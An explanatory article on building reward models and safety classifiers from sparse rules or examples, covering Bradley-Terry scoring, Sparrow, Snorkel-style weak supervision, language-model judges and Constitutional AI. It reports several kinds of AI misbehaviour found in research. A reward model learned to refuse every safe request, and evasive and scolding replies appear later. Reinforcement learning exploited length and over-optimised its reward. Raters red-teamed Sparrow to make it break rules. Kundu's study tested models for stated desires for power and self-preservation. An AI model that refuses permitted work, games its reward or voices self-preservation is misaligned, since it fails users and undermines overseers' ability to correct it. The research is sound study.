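# Training reward models and safety classifiers from a few rules or examples

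## From a short specification to a training signal

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This stage gives developers little control over how the model behaves, such as whether it answers a medical question, how it refuses a dangerous request, or what tone it takes with someone in distress. Developers settle these questions in a further stage of training, in which every response the model produces needs a judgement, either a label ("allowed" or "not allowed") or a score for how good it was. A training run requires thousands of these judgements.

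The people who know what they want cannot supply that many judgements. A safety team can write a page of rules, or spend an afternoon with clinicians and judge a handful of cases. A specification is the set of rules, principles or judged examples in which people state what they want from a system. It is sparse if it directly covers only a small part of the cases the system will handle, and nearly all specifications are sparse. Over the past decade, researchers have developed several ways to turn a sparse specification into a signal that a computer can produce for any output without asking a person. The conversion always loses something, and much of the research concerns what is lost and how to recover it.

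### One page on self-harm

Take an invented developer of a general chat assistant who needs a written policy on self-harm, that is, a document saying which content is allowed and how the assistant should handle requests. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a model that classifies content against whatever written policy a developer supplies, recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria, and four to six short labelled examples near the boundary. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), which comes to about a page. For the substance, the developer borrows from a sample written policy that Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used in experiments at OpenAI. Condensed, the page reads:

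> Self-harm means deliberate injury to oneself, including suicide. A method is any detail that would help someone carry it out.
>
> 1. Answer requests for information, translation, recovery support or fiction on the subject, without describing a method.
> 2. When a user expresses a wish or intention to self-harm, acknowledge the feeling and point them to a crisis service they can reach.
> 3. When a user asks for a method or for encouragement, decline gently, then follow rule 2.
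> 4. Never reproach the user. If rules 1 and 3 conflict, follow rule 3.

Six judged cases go with it.

| Case | What the user wants | What the assistant does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A student asks why suicide rates differ between countries | Explains the main causes, with figures | Good |
| B | The same question | Declines and gives a helpline number | Bad |
| C | A novelist asks for a scene in which a character takes his own life | Writes the scene and leaves the method out | Good |
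| D | A user in France has felt low for weeks and wants it all to end | Acknowledges how she feels, asks whether she is safe, names a French crisis line | Good |
| E | The same message | Gives a US hotline number in one line | Bad |
| F | A user asks for the least painful method | Refuses and calls the request shameful | Bad |

A and B answer the same message, and so do D and E, so each two form a preference pair. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the better one.

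The page misses some conversations. A student jokes that an exam makes him want to die. A nurse asks at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous. A woman mentions giving away her belongings and, an hour later, asks how to write a will. OpenAI describes the last kind of risk, where the signals are subtle and spread across many messages, as a difficult long-term challenge. Such conversations are rare, but a large service still handles many of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 people a week for every million weekly users, compared with six judged cases.

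### Reward models and safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that labels a request or a response as allowed or not allowed. The traditional way to build one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), is to curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a written policy and train the classifier on them. The classifier outputs a probability that a text is unsafe, and each training step adjusts its parameters to make the correct label more probable. The written policy is not an input to the classifier, so the classifier has to learn the boundary between allowed and not allowed from what the flagged examples have in common.

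A reward model gives a response a single number, r, with higher numbers for better responses. Asking people for such numbers directly works badly, since one labeller's 6 is another's 8. Developers usually ask which of two responses to a prompt is better, and then fit the numbers to the choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

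Suppose a reward model gives reply D on the self-harm page a score of 2.0 and reply E a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer D 82 times in 100. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, which is 0.20 if the labeller picked D and 1.70 if they picked E. A training step moves the scores to reduce the loss, slightly if the labeller picked D and much more if they picked E.

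The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, and preference pairs alone do not make a 2.0 on one prompt comparable with a 2.0 on another. Disagreement among labellers shrinks the gap. If seven in ten labellers prefer one response, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85, whether the other three misread the instructions or had a good reason to differ.

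Reinforcement learning is the stage that uses the reward model. The trained model (the one whose behaviour the developer wants to change) receives a prompt and produces a response, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the trained model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over thousands of prompts. With no brake, the process would favour whatever text scored best, however strange, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the quantity that training maximises, on average over prompts x and responses y:

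r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the trained model, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the frozen copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty, whose average is known as the KL divergence. With β at 0.1, a response that is twenty times as likely under the trained model as under the frozen copy loses 0.3 from its score. The process needs an automatic scorer because the trained model keeps generating new responses, which nobody can label in advance. A safety classifier can also feed into the reward, or it can filter messages in the finished product.

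### Sparrow and the price of human labels

DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue system from 2022, relied on people for all the judging needed to turn its specification into a training signal. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke the goals "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 short rules, such as bans on financial advice and threatening statements. Paid raters picked the best of several candidate replies. In a separate task, they received a single rule, tried to talk the system into breaking it, and recorded whether they had succeeded.

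Raters' choices between responses produced about 50,000 comparisons, and DeepMind added 23,412 from an earlier project. Raters' attempts to make Sparrow break a rule produced 14,576 dialogues. DeepMind fitted preference reward models to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. It also trained a separate classifier that took in a dialogue and the text of a rule and answered yes or no to whether Sparrow had broken the rule. It then used reinforcement learning to train Sparrow on the sum of the preference and rule scores. After this training, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

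Annotating more than 14,000 conversations for Sparrow's 23 rules took a lot of labour, and coverage was still uneven. The rule against claiming feelings received 4,302 ratings and the rule against sexual aggression 284, because DeepMind limited how much distressing material it showed raters. Sparrow did worse on the rules with less data. A written policy on self-harm would face the same problem. Each revision would also add work, because new guidelines often mean relabelling old data or collecting more, as Mu and colleagues point out.

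### What goes missing along the chain

Sparrow's successors replaced much of the human labour, but they kept the same basic chain:

specification → labeller or grader → labels → trained scorer → trained model

A labeller is a person. A grader is a language model that judges whether a response meets a stated criterion. The trained scorer is a reward model or a safety classifier. Some methods skip a step. For instance, the Rule-Based Rewards method of Mu and colleagues feeds a grader's judgments on separate criteria directly into the reward.

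The specification may already fall short of what its writers want. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, and checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five models failed in 0.7% of cases where they answered alike, and in 9.7% of cases where they diverged most. It is odd for five quite different answers all to be wrong, and on inspection the researchers found principles that contradicted each other or could be read in more than one way. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because three language models did the checking by majority vote. If an objection from any one of them counts, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. OpenAI's specification was long and detailed, and a single-page one will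 have more gaps.

Labellers and graders then have to interpret the text. Zhang and colleagues gave three graders the complete specification, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Experts disagree too. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated replies to conversations about mental health and suicide for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this latitude in deciding which behaviour is better "alignment discretion" and compares it with the discretion of judges. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) likewise treats every preference label as a small act of interpretation, in which somebody decides which principle takes priority. Often nobody notices the decision. For example, when ranking replies about self-harm,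 some of OpenAI's annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users elsewhere. On the invented page, those annotators might well have preferred E to D.

A reward model can learn the wrong lesson even when every label is right. Mu and colleagues trained a reward model on safety data from experienced annotators, ran reinforcement learning against it, and got a model that refused every safe request in the evaluation. The annotators had ranked several replies to each prompt, but only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among the low-ranked replies. Refusals therefore appeared three times as often among the good examples as among the bad ones, so the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety data made up about 1% of the reward model's training set. The team fixed the data by adding a refusal marked as bad for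 each safe prompt. Case B on the self-harm page likewise provides a refusal marked as bad for one question.

Reinforcement learning adds a further loss because it rewards only what the scorer measures. When DeepMind trained Sparrow on preference scores alone, raters liked the replies much better, but the system broke more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced violations. However, no rule covered patterns across answers as a whole, and gender bias increased. On Winogender, a test of gender stereotypes scored from −1 to 1, with 0 as an even balance, the bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. If training goes far enough, it reaches over-optimisation, the point after which the reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls.

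### Rules and examples

A specification can consist of rules, examples or both, and the two have opposite weaknesses. A rule states where the boundary is, but its words are open to interpretation. For example, Rule 1 of the self-harm page forbids describing a method, and the definition covers any detail that would help. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the novelist's scene breaks this rule by mentioning a bridge.

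An example shows how to judge one case but not where the boundary lies. Reply E is bad, but that could be because it gave an American number, was only one line long or showed no sympathy. A reward model trained on D and E could fit the pair equally well by favouring local helplines, warm language or longer replies, and only more pairs chosen to separate these explanations would show which one it had learned. OpenAI's guide therefore recommends using both rules and examples, with examples on each side of the line. It also advises writers to avoid words such as "generally" and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

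Narrower rules leave less to interpretation. Glaese and colleagues had raters judge the same dialogues against specific harm rules and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement above chance, was 0.53 with the specific rules and 0.37 with the general one. Classifiers also did better with specific rules. The team trained two classifiers on the same 538 dialogues, one that received the text of each rule and one that learned only "safe" or "unsafe". AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random violation above a random harmless dialogue, was 0.85 for the classifier with the rules and 0.77 for the other. With half the training data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. Some of that advantage may come from other differences in how the team built the two classifiers. Narrow rules can also miss harms. When raters were given only the general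 rule and tried to make the system break it, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained harms that none of the specific rules mentioned.

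## Hand-written labelling functions and how their votes are combined

Someone who cannot label 50,000 cases by hand can often describe how to recognise some of them. In *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), the user writes these descriptions as labelling functions, short programs that each take a case and either vote on its label or abstain. The functions make mistakes and contradict one another, so a label model (a statistical model of how the votes arise) combines their votes into one probable label per case. The label model can estimate how accurate each function is without any true labels. The user then trains a reward model or safety classifier on the combined labels in the usual way.

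### Votes and abstentions

Suppose the developer with the self-harm page has a large pile of unlabelled pairs of replies and writes three functions:

1. If exactly one reply contains a word of reproach, such as "selfish" or "shameful", vote for the other reply.
2. If the user's message mentions suicide and exactly one reply gives a helpline number, vote for the reply with the number.
3. If exactly one reply opens with a refusal, vote for the other reply.

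Replies A and B went to the student who asked why suicide rates differ between countries. Function 1 abstains on them because neither reply reproaches anyone. Function 2 votes for B, the needless refusal with a helpline number, while function 3 votes for A. If replies D and E both give a helpline number, all three functions abstain because none checks which country the number is for.

Coverage is the share of cases on which a function votes, and accuracy is the share of those votes that are correct. Function 1 probably has low coverage and high accuracy, because few replies contain such words and those that do are usually bad. In the simplest model of Ratner and colleagues, a function with coverage β and accuracy α votes correctly with probability βα, wrongly with probability β(1 − α), and abstains with probability 1 − β. If the functions err independently once the true label is fixed, the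 probability of a row of votes is the product of these terms. The true label is unknown, so the model adds the probabilities under both possible labels, and an optimiser searches for the values of α and β that make the observed votes most likely.

Ratner and colleagues proved that, with a fixed set of labelling functions, the trained classifier's expected error falls as unlabelled cases are added, at the same rate as it would if hand-labelled cases were added. The proof makes two strong assumptions, that the votes follow the model and that they contain all the information about the label that the classifier could find in the text. The simplest version also assumes that the functions are between 80 and 90% accurate, roughly what the researchers had seen from their users.

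*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into software. In its user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times as fast with Snorkel, and the models scored 45.5% higher on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. The trained classifier can also handle cases that no function covers. In one task, Snorkel's developers wrote 33 functions to find sentences in which a drug causes a disease. All 33 abstained on a sentence about a muscle disorder that appeared after a patient received magnesium, but a neural network trained on the combined labels classified it correctly. The network had learned other features of the text that tend to occur alongside those the functions look for.

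### How agreement reveals accuracy

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, found a way to replace the optimiser with a formula that needs only three functions at a time. Write each vote v as +1 or −1 and the true label y as +1 or −1. The product v × y is +1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

a = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1

A coin flip has an a of 0 and a perfect voter has an a of 1. Nobody can compute a directly, because y is unknown. But y × y is always 1, so multiplying two votes together gives the same result as multiplying v1 × y by v2 × y. If the two voters' errors are independent given the truth, and each voter is equally accurate on both labels, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

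E12 = E[v1 v2] = a1 × a2

E12 is simply the share of cases on which voters 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree, which anyone can count. Two voters give one equation with two unknowns. A third voter brings the total to three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for voter 1 is

a1 = sqrt(E12 × E13 / E23)

Suppose three voters always vote and have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so their values of a are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The developer doesn't know these numbers and sees only how often the voters agree.

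| Voters | Cases on which they agree | Agreement minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 56% | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 54% | 0.08 |

The formula gives a1 = sqrt(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = sqrt(0.36) = 0.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.8. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6 for the other two voters. Voter 1 agrees with the others more often than they agree with each other, and if the voters err independently, this can only be because voter 1 is right more often.

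The solution is determined only up to a sign. Voters with accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would agree with one another exactly as often as voters with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the user can't tell from the counts whether the voters are mostly right or mostly wrong, and has to assume that the functions beat chance on average. With more than three functions, Fu and colleagues solve every valid group of three and take the mean or median of the estimates.

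Once the accuracies are known, Bayes' rule combines the votes. Suppose both labels are equally likely beforehand, voter 1 votes +1 and the other two vote −1. The odds in favour of +1 are

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 1.14

which is a probability of about 0.53. The best voter alone narrowly outweighs the other two. A majority vote would have chosen −1.

Weighting the votes gains little accuracy here. The weighted vote always follows voter 1, so it is right in 80% of cases, compared with 78.8% for a majority vote. The greater benefit is that the label model gives each label a probability. When all three voters agree, the probability is 0.93, so training can give that case much more influence than the one at 0.53. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula would be trained towards a score gap of 2.6 in the first case and 0.13 in the second.

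Ratner and colleagues found in their work on Snorkel that weighting the functions' votes helps most when each case gets a moderate number of votes. When most cases get one vote or none, there are few conflicts to resolve, and when every case gets a great many independent votes, the majority is nearly always right. Across five applications, the gain from weighting ranged from 0.1 to 7 percentage points.

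### Functions that share their errors

The formula depends on independent errors and can fail badly without them. Keep voter 1 at 0.8, and let voters 2 and 3 be copies of one function with accuracy 0.7, such as two searches for nearly the same phrase. Voter 1 agrees with each copy just as often as it agreed with the old voter 2, so E12 and E13 are both 0.24. The copies always agree with each other, so E23 is 1. The formula then gives

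a1 = sqrt(0.24 × 0.24 / 1) = 0.24

a2 = a3 = sqrt(0.24 × 1 / 0.24) = 1

The label model estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and voter 1 is 62% accurate. It therefore gives every case the copies' label with complete confidence, and 70% of its labels are correct, compared with 80% for voter 1 alone.

Partial overlap between voters causes the same problem as exact copies and is harder to notice. Suppose voters 2 and 3 each have accuracy 0.7 and agree on 75% of cases, whereas they would agree on 58% if their errors were independent. E23 is now 0.5, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 0.85 each and voter 1's at 0.67. When voters 2 and 3 vote together against voter 1, the label model gives their label a probability of 0.94, but that label is correct only 45% of the time.

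Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example with ten functions. Five always vote alike and are 50% accurate, while the other five vote independently and are 99% accurate. The best-fitting model that assumes all ten are independent puts the accuracy of the first five at 100% and that of the other five at 50%.

Both versions of the method can account for correlated functions. *Data Programming* let users declare that two functions were near-duplicates, or that one usually corrected the other. Snorkel instead searches the votes for pairs that agree more than their estimated accuracies would explain, and adds a term for each such pair. Participants in the user study wrote 125 functions for finding married couples in text, many of them redundant. With the correlations included, the pooled functions reached an F1 score of 56.6, against 50.0 for the best individual's set. (F1 combines precision,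 the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that get flagged; 100 is perfect.) The search can't detect an error that all the functions share to a similar degree, because no pair stands out and the votes look the same as if the functions were accurate.

### Prompts as labelling functions

Some rules are hard to write as code. A reply can reproach a user without using a harsh word, so no list of phrases will catch every case. In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) therefore wrote their labelling functions as questions for a language model. Each function has a template, such as "Does the following comment ask the reader to do something?", and a map from answers to votes. For detecting spam in YouTube comments, "yes" is a vote for spam and any other answer is an abstention, because a comment that asks for nothing may be spam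 or harmless.

A prompt matches text more loosely than code does, even when it asks about particular words. One function written in code searched for variations of "check out" and found 45% of the spam, and all the comments it flagged were spam. A prompt that asked whether a comment contained the words "check out" found 58% of the spam, because the language model also matched similar phrases, but only 76% of the comments it flagged were spam.

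Smith and colleagues translated existing sets of coded functions into prompts, combined the answers with the three-voter method of Fu and colleagues, and trained a small classifier on the labels. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on answers to one direct question, such as "Is the following comment spam?" The results with T0++, an open model trained to follow many kinds of prompts, were:

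| Task | One direct question | Several prompts combined | Functions in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam (accuracy) | 58.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Text-message spam (F1) | 83.2 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Finding married couples (F1) | 41.5 | 62.9 | 37.9 |

Breaking the question up helped on all three tasks, but it was less reliable with three small models from OpenAI's InstructGPT family. For all three models, combined prompts beat the direct question on YouTube but did worse in four of the six comparisons on the other two tasks. The team ran these queries in early 2022, and language models have improved enormously since then, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The team's check for shared errors, which counted how often each pair of prompts gave the same wrong label, is still relevant. The errors overlapped relatively little with T0++ but strongly with Babbage, one of the InstructGPT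 models. Many of Babbage's prompts also voted on nearly every comment, partly because the model gave the same answer each time.

Several prompts to one language model all depend on the same reading of the text, so an error in that reading can affect every vote. For the student who says an exam makes him want to die, a developer might ask whether he expresses a wish to self-harm, whether he is in danger, and whether the reply should name a crisis line. A model that takes the idiom literally answers yes to all three. The three-voter formula treats those answers as independent support and raises its estimate of each prompt's accuracy. Using different models only partly helps, because their votes can also be correlated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) traces these correlations to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompt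 templates. It also argues that the correlations link many pairs of models, so they are hard to remove by sorting the models into separate families.

### A test on reward models

This method suits preference pairs because a function can vote +1 for one reply or −1 for the other. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) tested whether very simple functions could extend a small set of labelled pairs. They set aside part of each of four preference datasets for evaluation. In the three larger datasets, they kept the original labels on 1 to 10% of the pairs and used Snorkel to relabel the rest. They then trained a reward model on both the original and weak labels and measured how well it predicted the preferences in the evaluation set.

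Their functions compare surface features of the two replies. "Lexical diversity" is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains about 169,000 human judgements, and UltraFeedback contains judgements made by GPT-4. The last column uses a version of UltraFeedback that the company Argilla re-scored from GPT-4's ratings of separate qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness.

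| The function votes for the reply that | HH-RLHF coverage | HH-RLHF accuracy | Re-scored UltraFeedback accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 88.5% | 52.4% | 67.4% |
| is harder to read | 74.5% | 52.7% | 57.8% |
| has lower lexical diversity | 50.8% | 53.7% | 63.9% |
| is more positive in tone | 83.7% | 52.4% | 55.9% |
| contains more numbers | 7.0% | 53.3% | 71.7% |
| matches more "good" and fewer "bad" text patterns | 27.9% | 54.4% | 60.8% |
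| has fewer offensive words | 1.3% | 60.0% | not used |
| has fewer harmful words | 4.4% | 57.8% | not used |
| has fewer obscene words | 1.9% | 57.3% | not used |

The team looked at labelled pairs to decide which way each function should vote and where it should abstain, so this was not a test of labelling without any true labels. In the GPT-4 collections, the preferred replies contained more harmful words than the rejected ones. The team doubted that this pattern would hold in new data, and sensibly declined to write functions that rewarded harmful words.

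On HH-RLHF, the label model chose the human-preferred reply in 53% of the weakly labelled pairs, barely above chance. It reached 57% on the original UltraFeedback and 64% on the re-scored version. Combining the functions usually added little to using length alone. The length function, with a random choice wherever it abstains, scores within about 1.2 points of the label model on the labelled part of all four collections, and slightly better on two of them. Some of the functions probably measure the same thing, since longer replies repeat more words, which lowers lexical diversity, and have more room for numbers. Length is also a well-known source of bias in human and AI preferences.

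Functions this weak give the three-voter formula very little signal. An accuracy of 52.4% corresponds to an a of 0.048, so two such functions with independent errors would agree only about 0.23 percentage points more often than they disagreed. Measuring that difference to within a tenth of its size would take about 19 million pairs, and even a small correlation between the functions' errors would swamp it.

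The confidence scores also seem to be inflated by overlapping votes. In the re-scored UltraFeedback, the label model gave 27,470 of 51,531 pairs a confidence of at least 95%. If its scores had been accurate, it would have been right on at least 74% of all the pairs, but it was right on only 64%. None of the functions checks whether an answer is true. When an HH-RLHF prompt asked for the year Nebraska joined the union, the label model preferred the reply "What year?" to "1867".

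Even so, the weak labels sometimes helped. With 5% of the original UltraFeedback labels (2,419 pairs), the reward model scored an F1 of 61.34. Adding the 1,890 weakly labelled pairs with the highest confidence raised it to 63.42, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.28. The pattern depended on how many original labels there were and how good the functions were:

| Collection | Original labels | F1 without weak labels | Best F1 with weak labels | F1 with all weak labels |
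|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.50 | 57.65 | 52.09 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.14 | 54.06 | 51.74 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,838 | 64.30 | 64.73 | 58.30 |
| UltraFeedback | 968 | 58.12 | 60.77 | 58.81 |
| UltraFeedback, re-scored | 5,726 | 71.60 | 73.51 | 65.61 |
| UltraFeedback, re-scored | 1,146 | 65.11 | 68.28 | 64.54 |

The small gains are somewhat doubtful because each "best" score is the highest of between 4 and 14 runs, picked on the same evaluation set that produced the score, so luck will have inflated it. The losses from adding every weak label are larger and appear in all but one row. They grow with the number of original labels, which makes sense because a reward model that already predicts 60% of preferences correctly gains nothing from 130,000 labels that are 53% correct and outnumber the original labels nine to one.

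The largest gain came from MT-Bench, a small collection judged mostly by graduate students. The team kept all of the roughly 900 original labelled training pairs and had two language models write new replies to prompts from other sources. Adding 16,622 weakly labelled pairs of these replies raised F1 from 71.23 to 78.24. But the evaluation set had only 386 pairs, so chance alone moves a score by about two points in either direction, and the results were erratic. Adding 1,902 weak pairs gave 77.25, while adding 4,372 gave 71.73. All 13 runs with weak labels beat the baseline, which suggests the gain is real even if its size is uncertain. The labelling functions were also more accurate on this collection, at 58 to 70%.

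Hauptvogel and colleagues tested only how well these reward models predict preferences, and did not train a language model against any of them. A reward model trained partly on labels from a word counter may do well on held-out pairs and still be a poor target for reinforcement learning, because the language model can easily raise its reward by writing more words.

### Rankings and panels of judges

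Human labellers and graders often rank several replies at once or score each one. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise choices, so two functions can agree on some of them and differ on others. The label model then has to work with degrees of agreement. Combining the six choices one at a time can also produce a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. One solution is to give each reply a hidden score, as the Bradley-Terry formula does, and each judge a sharpness s:

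P(judge prefers a to b) = sigmoid(s × (r(a) − r(b)))

A judge with s near 0 picks between replies almost at random, and one with a large s nearly always picks the better reply. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) lists several recent methods of this kind for language-model judges.

These methods have become more relevant as developers have moved from single graders to panels. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining the verdicts of 11 to 20 language models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels. The standard label model in the table is a descendant of Snorkel that assumes all the votes share one hidden cause, the true label.

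| Collection | Majority vote | Standard label model | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8 | 57.0 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.9 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

The standard label model beat a majority vote by more than 10 points on Summarize but lost by nearly 13 on PKU-SAFER, the dataset closest to a written safety policy. A developer without labels could not tell which case applied to them. Zhao and colleagues attribute such failures to hidden factors that influence many judges at once, such as a preference for long answers.

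Their alternative, CARE, allows for at least two hidden causes: the true quality of a reply and something else that affects the judges. It first identifies directly linked judges by separating correlations confined to a few judges from those shared by the whole panel. CARE-Tensor then sorts the judges into three groups with independent errors and solves for the hidden causes from how the groups vote together, much as the three-voter formula does with single voters. CARE-Tensor beat both the majority vote and the standard label model on all six collections. CARE-SVD, which uses only correlations between pairs of judges, did much worse than a majority vote on SHP.

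CARE still has to identify which hidden cause is quality. By default, it selects the one with the strongest shared effect on the judges' scores. If length had a stronger effect than quality, CARE would treat length as quality and discard actual quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a few human-rated examples when this seems likely. A developer who has such a trusted set also has less reason to infer accuracies from agreement. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) instead fits the weights of its labelling functions directly to a labelled set that takes annotators a few hours to produce.

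Other researchers have returned to functions written in code, but have a language model write them. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a language model write short judging programs, combined their votes with a label model and trained reward models on the result. The programs cost almost nothing to run, and a safety team can read them. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) applied a similar idea to search, with programs written separately for each topic at a one-time cost of less than $0.50. On three years of a standard search test, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. However, relevance to a search topic is much easier to capture in code than a gentle refusal, and the researchers left for future work how well the programs judge pages stuffed with keywords to fool them.

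## Preference labels from general written principles

Labelling functions need someone to name the features that good replies share, which is hard for qualities like tact or gentleness. A language model can instead choose between two replies using a general principle, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful one. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this to replace all human labels on harmlessness. They called their list of 16 principles, many of them similar, a constitution. The general technique became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

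### From a principle to a reward

Anthropic began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything. This model answered prompts written to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer in the light of a principle and rewrote it, four times per prompt. Anthropic then fine-tuned another model on the rewrites, so that it already avoided the worst replies. The AI-feedback stage started from there:

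1. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to a prompt.
2. A second language model, the feedback model, receives a few solved examples, then the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two replies marked A and B.
3. A program reads the probability that the feedback model gives to each option and rescales the two so that they add up to 1.
4. A reward model learns to score replies so that its predictions match these probabilities.
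5. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model against the reward model.

Suppose A is reply D from the self-harm page, which names a French crisis line, and B is reply E, which gives an American number. If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the label is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 in favour of D. The loss on this soft label is lowest when the reward model scores D above E by log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, however doubtful the feedback model was. Soft labels worked much better for Bai and colleagues, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly accurate.

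Asking the feedback model to reason step by step improved its judgement but made its probabilities too extreme. The reasoning usually ended by naming an option, so the label came out close to 0 or 1, and the trained model drifted towards extreme replies. The team therefore clamped every label to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the target gap between the two replies' reward scores at 0.41. Clamping is crude because a near-certain judgement and a mildly confident one get the same label, but this range worked better than a looser one of 0.2 to 0.8.

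Anthropic labelled 182,831 pairs for harmlessness this way and added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the labels. When crowdworkers compared models with 52 billion parameters, they judged the model trained on this mix less harmful than one trained only on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. The model trained on the mix also almost never dodged a sensitive question.

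The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model trained on human labels, which came from an earlier project whose crowdworkers had tended to reward evasive refusals. In the new evaluation, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained their objections, so the model was judged by a different standard from the one it had learned. This mismatch also illustrates the method's main attraction, which is that Anthropic could change its standard by editing a few sentences instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. When too much training produced scolding replies and stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve.

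### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how minimal a constitution could be. One set of principles targeted five specific traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. A second set had nine differently worded principles for judging which response was better for humanity. In the cleanest comparison, the feedback model labelled the same pairs of responses under each set, so any difference between the two resulting reward models came from the principles.

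The researchers tested the reward models on questions with one risky and one harmless answer. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on several traits. They did worst on insistence on self-identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers suggested that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. The general principles also seemed to work only for the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same labels did much worse.

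General principles did surprisingly well on ordinary harmfulness. Kundu and colleagues used them with a broader set of 97,706 questions to train a reward model. It beat a model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness when both were tested on 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers had all agreed.

During reinforcement learning, the model became evasive after about 250 training steps unless the team mixed in human labels for helpfulness. With those labels, it was as helpful as a model trained by the standard Constitutional AI method and nearly as harmless. Usefulness is presumably good for humanity too, but it probably decided few of the other labels because the questions had been written to expose dangerous traits.

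The trained model also picked up a position on sharing political opinions, which none of the nine principles mentions. When asked whether it would say "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", it declined to give an opinion and said that people should decide such issues. Kundu and colleagues consider it a significant drawback that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model uses its training data to interpret a phrase like "good for humanity", which may favour the perspectives most common in that data. Developers may not notice how the model has filled such gaps before they release it.

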